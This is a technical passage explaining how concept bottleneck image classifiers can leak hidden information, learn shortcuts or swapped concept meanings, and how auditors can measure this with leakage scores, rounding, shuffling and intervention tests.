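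Raman and colleagues see promise in the newer designs, partly because these did better under contrived changes. The masking results are less encouraging. On birds, the probabilistic system's values hardly changed whichever part the team hid, which gives no evidence that "tail colour" depends on the tail. On the artificial shapes, the concept embedding model distinguished relevant from irrelevant regions much less well than the standard one. Only the everyday scenes show a clear relative improvement.

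More varied training data seems to help. In a third test, the team compared a detector's outputs on pairs of images that had the same true value for its concept but different values for others. The largest differences shrank as the training set covered more combinations of concepts. With half the available combinations, they were 0.06 on the artificial shapes and 0.14 on the real photographs. Some of that 0.14 may be ordinary error, because two real photographs of red wings also differ in the wings themselves. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) similarly concludes, from synthetic and real images, that detectors can learn the right features if the link between features and labels is clear and concepts do not always occur together.

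### When training leaves the meaning open

The detectors above had labels for their own concepts, but engineers sometimes save the cost of labelling by training the first stage on final answers alone. They then rely on a fixed logical rule in the second stage to give the concepts their meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that this often fails. It defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but uses concepts that differ from the intended ones.

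Take a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and suppose its two detectors have swapped meanings:

| What is on the road | "Red light" output | "Pedestrian" output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | go |
| Red light only | no | yes | stop |
| Pedestrian only | yes | no | stop |
| Both | yes | yes | stop |

Every decision is correct. The table covers all possible situations, so more training images would not reveal the swap, which is one of many shortcuts. The empty road has to produce "no, no", the only pair that leads to "go", but each of the other three situations can produce any of the three pairs that lead to "stop". So $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ assignments of outputs to situations give perfect decisions, and only one of them is intended.

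The swap becomes dangerous when the rule changes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical ambulance that uses the same detectors but may pass a red light in an emergency. If a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light, the detectors report a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The original car would stop, but its explanation would cite a red light that isn't there.

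In 2023, Marconato and colleagues also found poor concepts on real dashcam images. Their system used 21 concepts to choose among four actions. Trained on the actions alone, it had an F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who compared only the action scores would choose the system with the worse concepts.

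Restricting each detector's input sometimes fixes the problem completely. On two simple tasks, between 83% and 100% of near-perfect models had learned a shortcut. None did once the team made each concept depend only on its own part of the input. In the car example, the same restriction rules out all 26 unintended assignments, although someone would first have to separate the traffic light from the rest of the scene. The restriction was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In an addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, the sums scored between 85 and 99, while the digits scored below 1.

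A concept bottleneck model usually learns its second stage as well, which leaves even more room for shortcuts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, counted the shortcuts for a system that decides whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd. They found 64 if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the system learns it. When they trained systems on the full range of digits without digit labels, the F1 scores (out of 1) were at least 0.90 for the answers but below 0.50 for the concepts, even after they matched outputs to digits in the most favourable way.

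They then left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A bottleneck trained on the rest scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs in its training data and 0.01 on the missing kind. One shortcut that would produce this pattern is to record only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second value from the first. This gives 1 for odd-even pairs and 0 when both digits are odd or both are even, but −1 for the missing pairs. Full digit labels raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40, because the second stage could still learn the wrong rule. Training the second stage directly on true digits as well raised it to 0.97.

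### Concept labels from foundation models

Another way to reduce the need for expert labels is to have a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model, produce them. Debole and colleagues compared machine-made labels with the datasets' own on three tasks: finding a red pill-shaped object in synthetic scenes, predicting the recorded gender of celebrities (the source of the celebrity scores mentioned earlier), and naming bird species. Within each task, all systems used the same list of concepts. The table shows the bottleneck supervised with the original labels and two supervised by the vision-language models CLIP and Grounding DINO.

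| Images | Source of concept labels | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes | Original | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Celebrities | Original | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Birds | Original | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On the celebrity images, the systems with machine labels even gave better answers than the one with original labels. The exception to the poor concepts was Grounding DINO's labels for birds, which had a precision (how often a label is right) of 0.97 and a recall (the share of true cases found) of 0.90. On the celebrity images, its precision was only 0.56 and its recall 0.54. A developer can't assume that an annotator that works on one kind of image will work on another.

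The absolute AUC values look odd, because an AUC of 0.25 would normally mean that a detector tends to score images without the concept above images with it. That seems unlikely for most of 112 concepts, so the gaps between systems are safer to rely on than the values themselves. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may well label better, but Debole and colleagues point out that developers of these systems tend to avoid larger models because of the computing power they need.

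Some machine-made concepts describe things that no image could show. When earlier developers had language models write concepts for the bird task, the lists included "a loud, melodious song" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", a measure used for minerals. A photograph contains no sound, so any value for the song must come from something else.

### Checks for an auditor

Measuring each concept's accuracy separately catches the cruder failures, whereas an average over all concepts can hide one bad detector among ten. A few hundred hand-labelled frames would expose the swapped driving system, because both outputs are wrong whenever only one of the two things is present. Raw accuracy also makes detectors of rare findings look better than they are. If 95% of knees have no cysts, a detector that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate. The test labels also have to describe the individual image. If they repeat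 what is typical of the species, a network that infers tail colour from the head will score well even on photographs that don't show the tail.

An auditor can detect a stand-in only with images where one of the correlated concepts is present and the other is absent. Suppose the "bone spurs" detector from the earlier example has learned joint narrowing instead, and the two findings agree in 950 of 1,000 test knees. The detector is then 95% accurate overall but wrong on all 50 knees where the findings differ. A random sample of 100 knees would contain only about five of these, so the auditor may have to search for them.

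This works only for stand-ins that the auditor has thought of. Masking parts of the image can reveal others, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray, if the auditor compares the effect with that of masking the concept's own region. But some concepts, such as "blurry", have no region of their own, and masking can't separate two properties of the same object. Masking a cherry removes both its colour and its shape, so the auditor still needs a photograph of something that shares only one of them, such as a strawberry.

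## Can an auditor measure how much is hidden?

Consider 1,000 knees without bone spurs, 500 with severe arthritis and 500 with mild arthritis. The first stage gives each knee a spur probability of either 0.1 or 0.3. A person reads both values as "absent", which is correct but doesn't indicate severity. But suppose the value is 0.3 for 450 of the severe knees and only 50 of the mild ones. A second stage that treats 0.3 as severe and 0.1 as mild will be right 90% of the time.

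Knowing the value reduces the second stage's uncertainty about severity from one bit to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the value carries about 0.53 bits that the reader doesn't get. Rounding both values to "absent" removes all of it.

In a real system nobody knows these proportions in advance, so an auditor has to estimate them from test cases. Researchers have proposed several methods, and each can miss things that another would catch.

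### Comparing accuracy

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy when the auditor rounds every soft value to yes or no. In the knee example, accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. The auditor needs test cases with known answers and a way to change the values between the stages, but doesn't need true concept labels.

A drop doesn't always mean that something was hidden. A second stage trained on probabilities may do badly on exact zeros and ones just because they are unfamiliar. The auditor can avoid this by training a new second stage on the rounded values, but then the test no longer describes the system in use. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. If the detector gives spurs a probability of 0.55, a good second stage should give that finding less weight than a more certain one. The test can also miss hidden information, because rounding doesn't remove what the first stage passes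 on through false entries.

A stricter approach is to work out how accurate anyone could be with the true concepts alone. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as any accuracy above that ceiling:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{system's accuracy} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\ 0)$$

The clearest case uses small pictures of clothing and eight concepts such as "tops". A top can be a T-shirt, a pullover or a shirt, so a system that knew only the true concepts would have to guess among them and could reach at most 60.0% accuracy. A standard bottleneck reached 91.2%. The difference, $\Lambda$, is about 31 percentage points.

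This measure needs true concept labels, because the auditor estimates the ceiling by training a classifier on them. If the classifier is too simple, the ceiling will be too low, and a system that doesn't leak will appear to. A leaky system can stay below the ceiling if it gets many concepts wrong and uses hidden information to recover only part of the lost accuracy. Systems with a side channel can exceed the ceiling by design, so Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt them.

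The ceiling also depends heavily on how people labelled the concepts. The usual bird labels, shared by all photographs of a species, identify the species, so the ceiling is 100% and no system can exceed it, however much it leaks. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead trained classifiers on the dataset's original labels for each photograph. The best reached 37.5%, while widely used concept models report more than 70%. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and an image can show more than a yes-or-no label records. Still, the same system could have a $\Lambda$ of zero with the shared labels and over 30 points with the original ones.

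### Counting the extra bits

Parisini and colleagues measure the information directly, which works even where accuracy has no room to rise. Their *concepts-task leakage score* puts a number on the comparison described earlier between the machine's version of a concept and the true one. Let $R(v) = I(v; y)/H(y)$ be the share of the uncertainty about the answer $y$ that a value $v$ removes. For concept $i$, with machine value $\hat{c}_i$ and true value $c_i$, the score is

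$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\bigl(0,\ R(\hat{c}_i) - R(c_i)\bigr)$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. In the knee example, the true value is always "absent" and carries no information, so the score is $0.53 - 0 = 0.53$. If the machine's value is less informative than the true one, the score is zero, because this indicates a poor detector rather than leakage.

The *interconcept leakage score* does the same for each pair of different concepts $i$ and $j$. It is positive when the machine's values for "bone spurs" and "joint narrowing" reveal more about each other than the radiologists' findings do. If $S(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ stands for the information that two values share, scaled by their own uncertainties, the score is

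$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ S(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\bigr), \quad i \neq j$$

A system's overall scores are averages over all concepts and over all pairs, which can hide a serious leak. If one of 112 concepts has a score of 0.5 and the rest have zero, the average is below 0.005, so an auditor should look at the individual scores too.

Both scores require a test set with true concept labels. Parisini and colleagues estimate the information with a nearest-neighbour method. For each test case, the method finds the three cases most similar on both quantities together, and compares how tightly cases cluster there with how tightly they cluster on each quantity alone. Unlike the purity test described earlier, it doesn't train a predictor for each pair of concepts. The Oracle Impurity Score, an older score that does train these predictors, varied widely from one run to the next.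 It was also well above zero for systems with independent training and yes-or-no values, where the new scores were close to zero.

The scores are better for ranking systems than for certifying a single system. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one system leaks more than another only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, their criterion does not rank the systems. Comparing scores across papers is also risky. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, reuses both scores but scales the interconcept score slightly differently.

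### How well the scores predict behaviour

To test whether the scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a system's concept values with the true ones. They then measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a second stage trained on true concepts. A large shortfall means the system's second stage depends on something the true values lack.

Leakage can be completely invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Two systems trained on pictures of coloured shapes both got essentially every concept and every answer right. When they were given the true concept values, one matched the reference and the other fell 67 percentage points below it. The leakage scores did distinguish the two systems.

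Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. For the interconcept score, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five of the eight cases. For the older score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The concepts-task correlation was weakest on the only medical dataset, images of skin lesions, where the score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall between systems. The systems differed mainly in the weight $\lambda$ on concept errors and in whether they passed on probabilities or log-odds, so the correlations may not hold for other designs.

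### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never to zero. When $\lambda$ was above about 10, the systems sometimes failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Using log-odds instead of probabilities increased leakage, even at high $\lambda$. Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A second stage that is too simple can also cause leakage, even though designers often choose a simple one to make the system easier to understand. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two findings is present. A weighted sum can't express this rule. Joint training can compensate by lowering one finding's value whenever both are present, which moves part of the rule into the concepts. In the team's tests, limiting the second stage to weighted sums increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons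 where the task needed a more complex rule.

Measurement is harder for concept embedding models. For each concept, the model produces two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", with 16 numbers each in these tests. It blends the lists according to the concept's probability and passes the blend to the second stage, but the reader sees only the probability. Parisini and colleagues found that answer accuracy rose with the amount of information about the answer in the lists, but not with concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result on the bird data, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged.

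Stronger concept supervision made the visible probabilities look cleaner, but the lists held more information about other concepts. An auditor who scored only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that leakage had fallen. Scoring the lists is also difficult, because estimates of mutual information are biased in ways that depend on how many numbers are involved. The auditor therefore can't subtract the estimate for a yes-or-no label from the estimate for a list of 16 numbers.

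The team also found what it calls *alignment leakage*. During training, these models sometimes receive true concept values in place of their own predictions. On two of the five datasets, they learned to put more information about the answer into whichever list matched the true value. Supplying the correct concept then improves the answer partly because doing so selects the more informative list. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the design may be unsuitable for high-risk uses, while Espinosa Zarlenga, who led its development, argues that some leakage is benign.

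### Starting from the true concepts

The concepts-task score is computed on one concept at a time, and the interconcept score on pairs of concepts. Both can miss information spread across several values. Suppose the probabilities of "bone spurs" and "joint narrowing" are each independently 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chance, and arthritis is severe exactly when the two match. Neither probability alone helps predict severity or the other probability, so both scores are zero, even though the two probabilities together determine severity.

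*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a measure that catches this, because it uses the whole list of concepts at once:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

This is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows all the true concepts, minus the uncertainty left once they also know the machine's values. To estimate it, the auditor trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the machine's values, then compares how well their predicted probabilities match the answers on new cases. In the opening example, the first classifier can only give 50% each time, for an average uncertainty of 1 bit. The second can give 90%, for an average of 0.47 bits. The difference is again 0.53 bits.

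The estimate will be too low if the classifier given the machine's values is too weak to recognise a code, and too high if the classifier given only the true concepts is poor. In simulations with known differences in leakage, estimates from XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, followed those differences most reliably. Random forests, which average many separate trees, often gave negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information. All the tests used artificial data, including a preliminary one on jointly trained bottlenecks, where the estimate fell as $\lambda$ rose.

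This measure also fails on the usual bird labels. The concept values together identify the species, so $H(y \mid c)$ is already zero. No system can reduce it further, and the measure would give zero for every bird classifier. The concepts-task score avoids this problem because a single attribute, such as wing colour, does not identify a species.

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) had earlier estimated the same quantity separately for different groups of cases. They used a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups through a series of questions. They first grew the tree on true yes-or-no concepts until no further question helped, then allowed questions about the probabilities of the concepts that had defined each group. All training cases in a group have the same true values for those concepts, so a new question can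 help only if the probabilities contain information beyond those values.

On handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s described by length, thickness and width, one such question removed 0.230 bits of uncertainty in a sequentially trained system and raised accuracy in its group from 45% to 58%. With joint training, the corresponding question removed 0.968 bits and raised accuracy to 81%. The method can also show where a leak occurs. With only 45 of the 112 bird concepts, red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers fell into the same group, and the tree could separate them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%.

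The drawback is that the tree replaces the system's own second stage, so the result describes what a tree can extract. A tree that adds one question at a time would also miss the example with matching values, because neither value helps without the other.

### A low score when the decision bypasses the concepts

The information scores all describe what the intermediate values contain, but none tests whether the decision depends on those values. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. Its benchmark includes pictures of fictional robots of two types. The researchers set the rule that links body parts to type, so they know the true concepts and can leave some out.

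They trained four designs with an incomplete concept list and computed the scores of Parisini and colleagues. They also ran a rounding test, giving each system back its own concept predictions as yes-or-no values. The last column shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots on which they intervened.

| Design | Concepts-task score | Interconcept score | Effect of rounding |
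|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The *energy-based* model has almost perfect leakage scores. It uses a single internal encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the type of robot. Until someone intervenes, it predicts the type from the image, not from the concepts, so the concept values contain almost no extra information. When the team supplied concept values, the model switched to predicting from those and its accuracy fell, by 40 to 45 points with machine-made concept lists.

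The standard bottleneck shows the opposite error. Its concepts-task score is about 30 times as high, but rounding its probabilities didn't hurt its performance. The team had trained the model's second stage on true yes-or-no concepts, so the extra information in the probabilities probably didn't affect its decisions. The leakage scores come from one training run per design, so small differences between them may not be meaningful. But the reason for the energy-based model's low score doesn't depend on the exact number.

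To detect a bypass, an auditor can try to predict the system's decisions from its displayed concept values. Saralajew and colleagues tried this on the bird data and could not reconstruct the decisions of concept embedding models, because the internal lists held the missing information. A leaky standard bottleneck would pass this test, since its values contain everything the second stage uses. The team therefore also measured how accurately a classifier could identify the species from the displayed values. When they restricted the first stage to small patches of the image, this accuracy fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the information about species had come from evidence spread across the image rather than from the small area where a person would look for a curved beak.

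A system can pass all of these tests even if its concepts have the wrong meanings. In the car from the previous section, the "red light" and "pedestrian" detectors have swapped meanings. If red lights and pedestrians are equally common and independent, each output carries as much information about stopping as the concept it is named after, and the two outputs are no more closely related than the true concepts. Rounding the outputs changes nothing, the system can't exceed a ceiling of 100%, and the true concepts already determine the answer. Every leakage measure is therefore zero, and the decisions can be reconstructed from the outputs.

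### When the true labels are missing or wrong

All of these measures except the rounding and reconstruction tests need true concept labels for the test cases. An outside auditor may not have these labels, and Skirzyński and colleagues point out that labelling costs more as the number of concepts grows. Labelling only a small sample saves money, but in simulations, the measure based on two classifiers gave less stable estimates on small datasets.

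Label errors also distort the scores. Suppose a finding agrees with the severity of arthritis 90% of the time and a detector identifies the finding perfectly. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, they agree with severity only 82% of the time and carry 0.32 bits of information about it. The detector's output still carries 0.53 bits, so a system that hides nothing gets a leakage score of 0.21. Labels that people inferred from the answer lower the score instead, because they already contain the information the auditor is looking for.

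An auditor who has the intermediate values but no labels can still round the values and count how many decisions change, or try to reconstruct the decisions from what the reader sees. If decisions change or the reconstruction fails, the concepts as the reader sees them don't fully explain what the system does.

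## What do intervention tests prove?

Rounding all the values at once can show that a decision depends on their decimals, but an overseer usually wants to know about a particular finding, such as whether bone spurs raised a knee's grade. The usual test is to replace the machine's value for that finding with the true one, run the second stage again and see whether the decision changes as an expert would expect. A change in the expected direction is good evidence that the decision depends on that finding, though only weak evidence that it depends on nothing else.

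### Correcting one knee X-ray

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the second stage uses only two findings, each scored from 0 to 3:

$$\text{grade} = 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{spurs}$$

For one knee, the first stage outputs 1.5 for narrowing and 2.5 for spurs, so the grade is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. The correct grade is 1. A radiologist looks at the image, sees that the supposed spur is an artefact, and changes 2.5 to 0. The second stage now outputs 0.9. The grade fell, as it should when a sign of disease is removed, and is now much closer to the correct grade.

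The correction changes an entry in the model, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. In that case, correcting a wrong entry for swelling could make the model's arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on their knee system without a radiologist taking part. A program replaced the system's values, one finding at a time, with the values radiologists had already recorded. It always used the same order, starting with the finding whose correction had helped most on a separate set of knees. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

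Most of the recorded findings came from a single radiologist, so the result suggests that one radiologist working with the system might do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues caution that showing this would take careful studies with people. Radiologists also use these findings when they assign the grade, so the true values already contain much of the answer.

The effect of corrections depended on the training method. The independent system was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint ones without corrections, but the most accurate when all ten findings were corrected. Its second stage had been trained on true findings, the same kind of input that full correction provides, while the other two had been trained on inputs less like these.

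Corrections also made the bird classifier substantially more accurate, but a large gain required several of them. The program corrected related concepts together, because a person looking at a wing can name its colour once instead of answering "red or not" and "black or not" separately. It chose these groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the results are optimistic, because the experiment assumed that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

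The independent system again gained the most. The sequential and joint bird classifiers passed on log-odds, which have no natural value for "definitely present", so the team chose the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they trained a joint classifier that passed on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error rate without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

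When the team trained the two stages of a knee system jointly, with a very low weight on concept errors ($\lambda = 0.01$), replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the system's error. The predicted values no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and the second stage had adapted to the mismatched values.

Replacing the small neural network in the second stage with a weighted sum also made corrections less effective, although the accuracy of grades and findings was similar before any corrections. The reason is unknown, but hidden information can't fully explain it, because it happened even in the independent system, whose second stage wasn't trained on the machine's values. An overseer therefore can't tell from ordinary accuracy figures how a system will respond to corrections.

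### Why a response does not rule out hidden information

Imagine another knee system that adds a quantity $h$, which it takes from some unlisted feature of the X-ray:

$$\text{grade} = 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{spurs} + h$$

If $h$ is 0.1 for our knee, the grade is 2.0 before the correction and 1.0 after it. The drop is 1.0, the same as before. The correction doesn't change $h$, so $h$ cancels out when the radiologist compares the two grades. The system with the hidden input even looks better, because its final grade is exactly right.

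The test also misses information hidden in the decimals, in this case because the correction deletes it. Once the true value of 0 replaces 0.3, an auditor can't tell from the new grade whether the second stage had been treating 0.3 as a sign of severe arthritis. A drop in accuracy after the correction is a warning, and Parisini and colleagues used such drops to check their leakage scores. But a gain doesn't rule out hidden information, because fixing the first stage's mistakes may improve accuracy more than losing the hidden information reduces it.

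The clearest evidence comes from networks that have no bottleneck at all. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to make them respond to corrections. An ordinary network has no entry labelled "fracture" for a doctor to change, so the method first trains a probe for the concepts on a small set of labelled images. When the doctor supplies a concept value, the method searches for new internal numbers that minimise

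$$\alpha \times \text{mismatch with the doctor's value} + \text{distance from the original numbers}$$

where the mismatch is between the doctor's value and the probe's estimate, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. The remaining layers then compute a new decision from the edited numbers.

Such corrections made ordinary networks more accurate on animal photographs but not on chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to tell whether the radiologist's report recorded any abnormality, and the concepts were 13 other labels from the same reports. The team then fine-tuned the later layers to give better answers after corrections. Corrections then became effective, and the tuned networks responded to them better than a jointly trained bottleneck did. The tuned networks were also more accurate without corrections, with an AUC of 0.808 compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck on one of the two X-ray collections.

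The fine-tuning left the earlier layers unchanged, so the internal numbers carried as much unnamed information about the X-ray as before. The editing step also changes those numbers as little as it can, so the later layers could still use anything else the network had picked up from the image. If a network with no bottleneck can pass the test, passing can't show that a bottleneck is working, though the training may well make a network rely more on the concepts, as Laguna and colleagues expect. This task probably also makes large gains easy, since someone who knows every finding nearly knows whether the X-ray shows any.

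Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that identifies birds from 22 named concepts and a deliberate side channel of 500 unnamed values. Its training rewarded correct answers when all the concepts were right. Without corrections, it identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. It also responded well to corrections, and after several it did better than that bottleneck did with all 22 concepts corrected. The extra accuracy very likely came from the unnamed values.

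Correcting a concept may change a model's output even if the original decision didn't use that concept. The energy-based model that Skirzyński and colleagues tested began to use its concepts only when someone intervened. In an ordinary bottleneck, the same second stage runs before and after the correction, so a change in its output shows that the output depends on the corrected value.

### Why corrections can stop working

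Corrections would be especially useful on poor images, such as a noisy X-ray that confuses the machine but a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding black and white specks to test images, affecting at most 10% of the image values. The systems had not seen such noise in training.

The table compares a plain bottleneck with a system that has a side channel. It shows the percentage of birds each identified correctly as the team corrected more of the concept groups.

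| Groups corrected | Plain, clean images | Plain, noisy images | Side channel, clean images | Side channel, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 90.4 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 18.7 |
| 80% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 40.6 |
| All | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

The noise made both systems fail at first, but corrections fully restored the plain one. A corrected concept becomes a fixed number, 1 for present and 0 for absent, whatever the image looks like. Once every entry is fixed, the noise cannot reach the second stage.

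In the other system, the side channel still carries values computed from the noisy image. Correcting the concepts doesn't change these values, which differ from anything the second stage received in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the resulting damage *leakage poisoning*. The side-channel system was right half the time, although a classifier that used only the corrected concepts could in principle have been right every time, because the shared species labels identify every bird.

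The two systems in the table also differ in other ways, but the team also tested the second one without its side channel. With everything corrected, that version identified 83.5% of birds in clean photographs and 83.8% in noisy ones. Results vary by about seven points between training runs, so the side channel's small benefit on clean images may be chance, but the loss of more than 30 points on noisy images is too large to be.

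Concept embedding models have the same weakness, even though they have no separate side channel. A correction makes the model use its "present" or "absent" list of values for the concept, but the model computes both lists from the image. When the team corrected every concept and plotted these values, clean and noisy images still formed separate clusters.

Their proposed remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of lists that is the same for all images, then adds image-specific information. It multiplies this information by $1 - H(\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the concept's predicted probability and $H(\hat{p})$ is the prediction's uncertainty in bits. At a probability of 0.95 the factor is about 0.71, and at 0.55 it is below 0.01. Noise tends to make concept predictions less certain, so the model removes most of the image-specific information when that information is likely to do harm.

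On animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, all of them corrected, MixCEM scored 98.0% on clean images and 83.7% on noisy ones. It did far better than concept embedding models on the noisy images, but still worse than it did on clean ones. Harmful information may also still get through when an image is too poor for even an expert to judge a concept and correct it.

Side channels cause a subtler problem even on clean images. If a radiologist deletes a false bone spur, the side channel may still carry the pattern that looked like one. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a system that learns how named and unnamed values vary together and updates both after a correction. In the simplest case, with one concept and one unnamed value,

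$$\text{new unnamed value} = \text{old unnamed value} + \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance of the concept}} \times \text{change in the concept}$$

If the unnamed value tends to rise by 0.5 when the log-odds of spurs rise by 1, lowering those log-odds by 4 also lowers the unnamed value by 2. This should help corrections take full effect, but it makes the response harder to interpret because part of the change in the decision now comes from values that nobody can read.

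### Tests for other influences

An auditor can look for other influences by keeping everything the reader sees the same, changing the rest, and checking whether the decision changes. The noisy bird photographs amount to such a test. Once every concept is corrected, a clean and a noisy photograph of the same bird have identical lists, so any difference in the answers must come from something outside the lists.

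A system that passes this test has no route around its concept values. But the test can't detect information hidden in those values, because correcting them erases it. The plain bottleneck in the table passed perfectly even though it was trained jointly, which makes leakage especially likely.

Rounding or coarsening the intermediate values tests whether the system relies on the decimals. Lockhart and colleagues and Skirzyński and colleagues have both used it on bottlenecks. If no decision changes, the system didn't need the extra precision for the cases tested. The auditor should count changed decisions and not just compare accuracy, since 50 grades that become wrong can cancel out 50 that become right. Rounding in steps shows how much precision the decisions depend on. If they stay the same when values are rounded to one decimal but change when values are rounded to yes or no, the second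 stage may only be distinguishing confident findings from doubtful ones, which a reader might consider legitimate. Rounding does not test for side channels or false entries.

Suppose the auditor randomly shuffles the spur probabilities among all the knees that the machine classifies as having no bone spurs. Each knee is still classified as having no spurs, and the second stage still receives numbers that occur in ordinary use, so unfamiliar zeros can't explain a drop in accuracy. In the earlier example with 1,000 such knees, shuffling would reduce accuracy from 90% to 50%, just as rounding did.

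If accuracy doesn't fall, the decimals of that concept gave the second stage no useful information beyond the yes-or-no reading. Shuffling one concept at a time also shows where a leak is, but it can create combinations of decimals that never occur together in practice. To avoid this, the auditor can exchange whole lists between knees with identical readings, but that takes many cases. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 possible patterns, so the 11,320 images in the knee test set would average only about eleven per pattern, and rare patterns would have fewer. With 112 bird concepts, a photograph might have no match.

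The same procedure works for a side channel. The auditor swaps the unnamed values between cases that have the same concepts and measures how much accuracy falls.

None of the experiments described so far shuffles values only within groups that look the same to a reader. A related technique, permutation importance, shuffles one input across all cases and measures how much the error grows. Laguna and colleagues note a loose connection between it and their own measure. But shuffling across all cases also changes what the reader sees, so it can't separate the hidden part of a value from the readable part.

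Correcting all ten knee findings tests the second stage on a list made by a person, because it then works entirely from radiologists' readings. Good results show that the second stage can grade knees from findings in their ordinary sense, but not that it used the machine's values in that sense.

This test is the same as rounding when the person and the machine agree on every finding. When they disagree, it can also expose information passed on through false entries. In the earlier task with $x$, $y$ and $z$, a first stage limited to yes-or-no values could make every answer correct by misstating some entries. Rounding would change nothing, but substituting a person's true list would reduce accuracy from 100% to at most 75%. Correcting ordinary mistakes usually raises accuracy, so when a system makes both kinds of false entry, the auditor sees only the net effect.

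Replacing the whole list can also miss swapped meanings. The car with the swapped "red light" and "pedestrian" detectors still makes the right decision when given a complete true list. Correcting a single entry exposes the problem. If only a pedestrian is present, the list shows only a red light. Deleting that false entry leaves the list empty, and the car drives on.

An auditor can also train a new first stage on the same concepts, starting from different random settings and preferably with different images, and connect it to the old second stage. If the original stages have developed a private code, the new first stage won't use it, and accuracy should fall. If accuracy holds, the decisions don't depend on a code that only the original pair shares.

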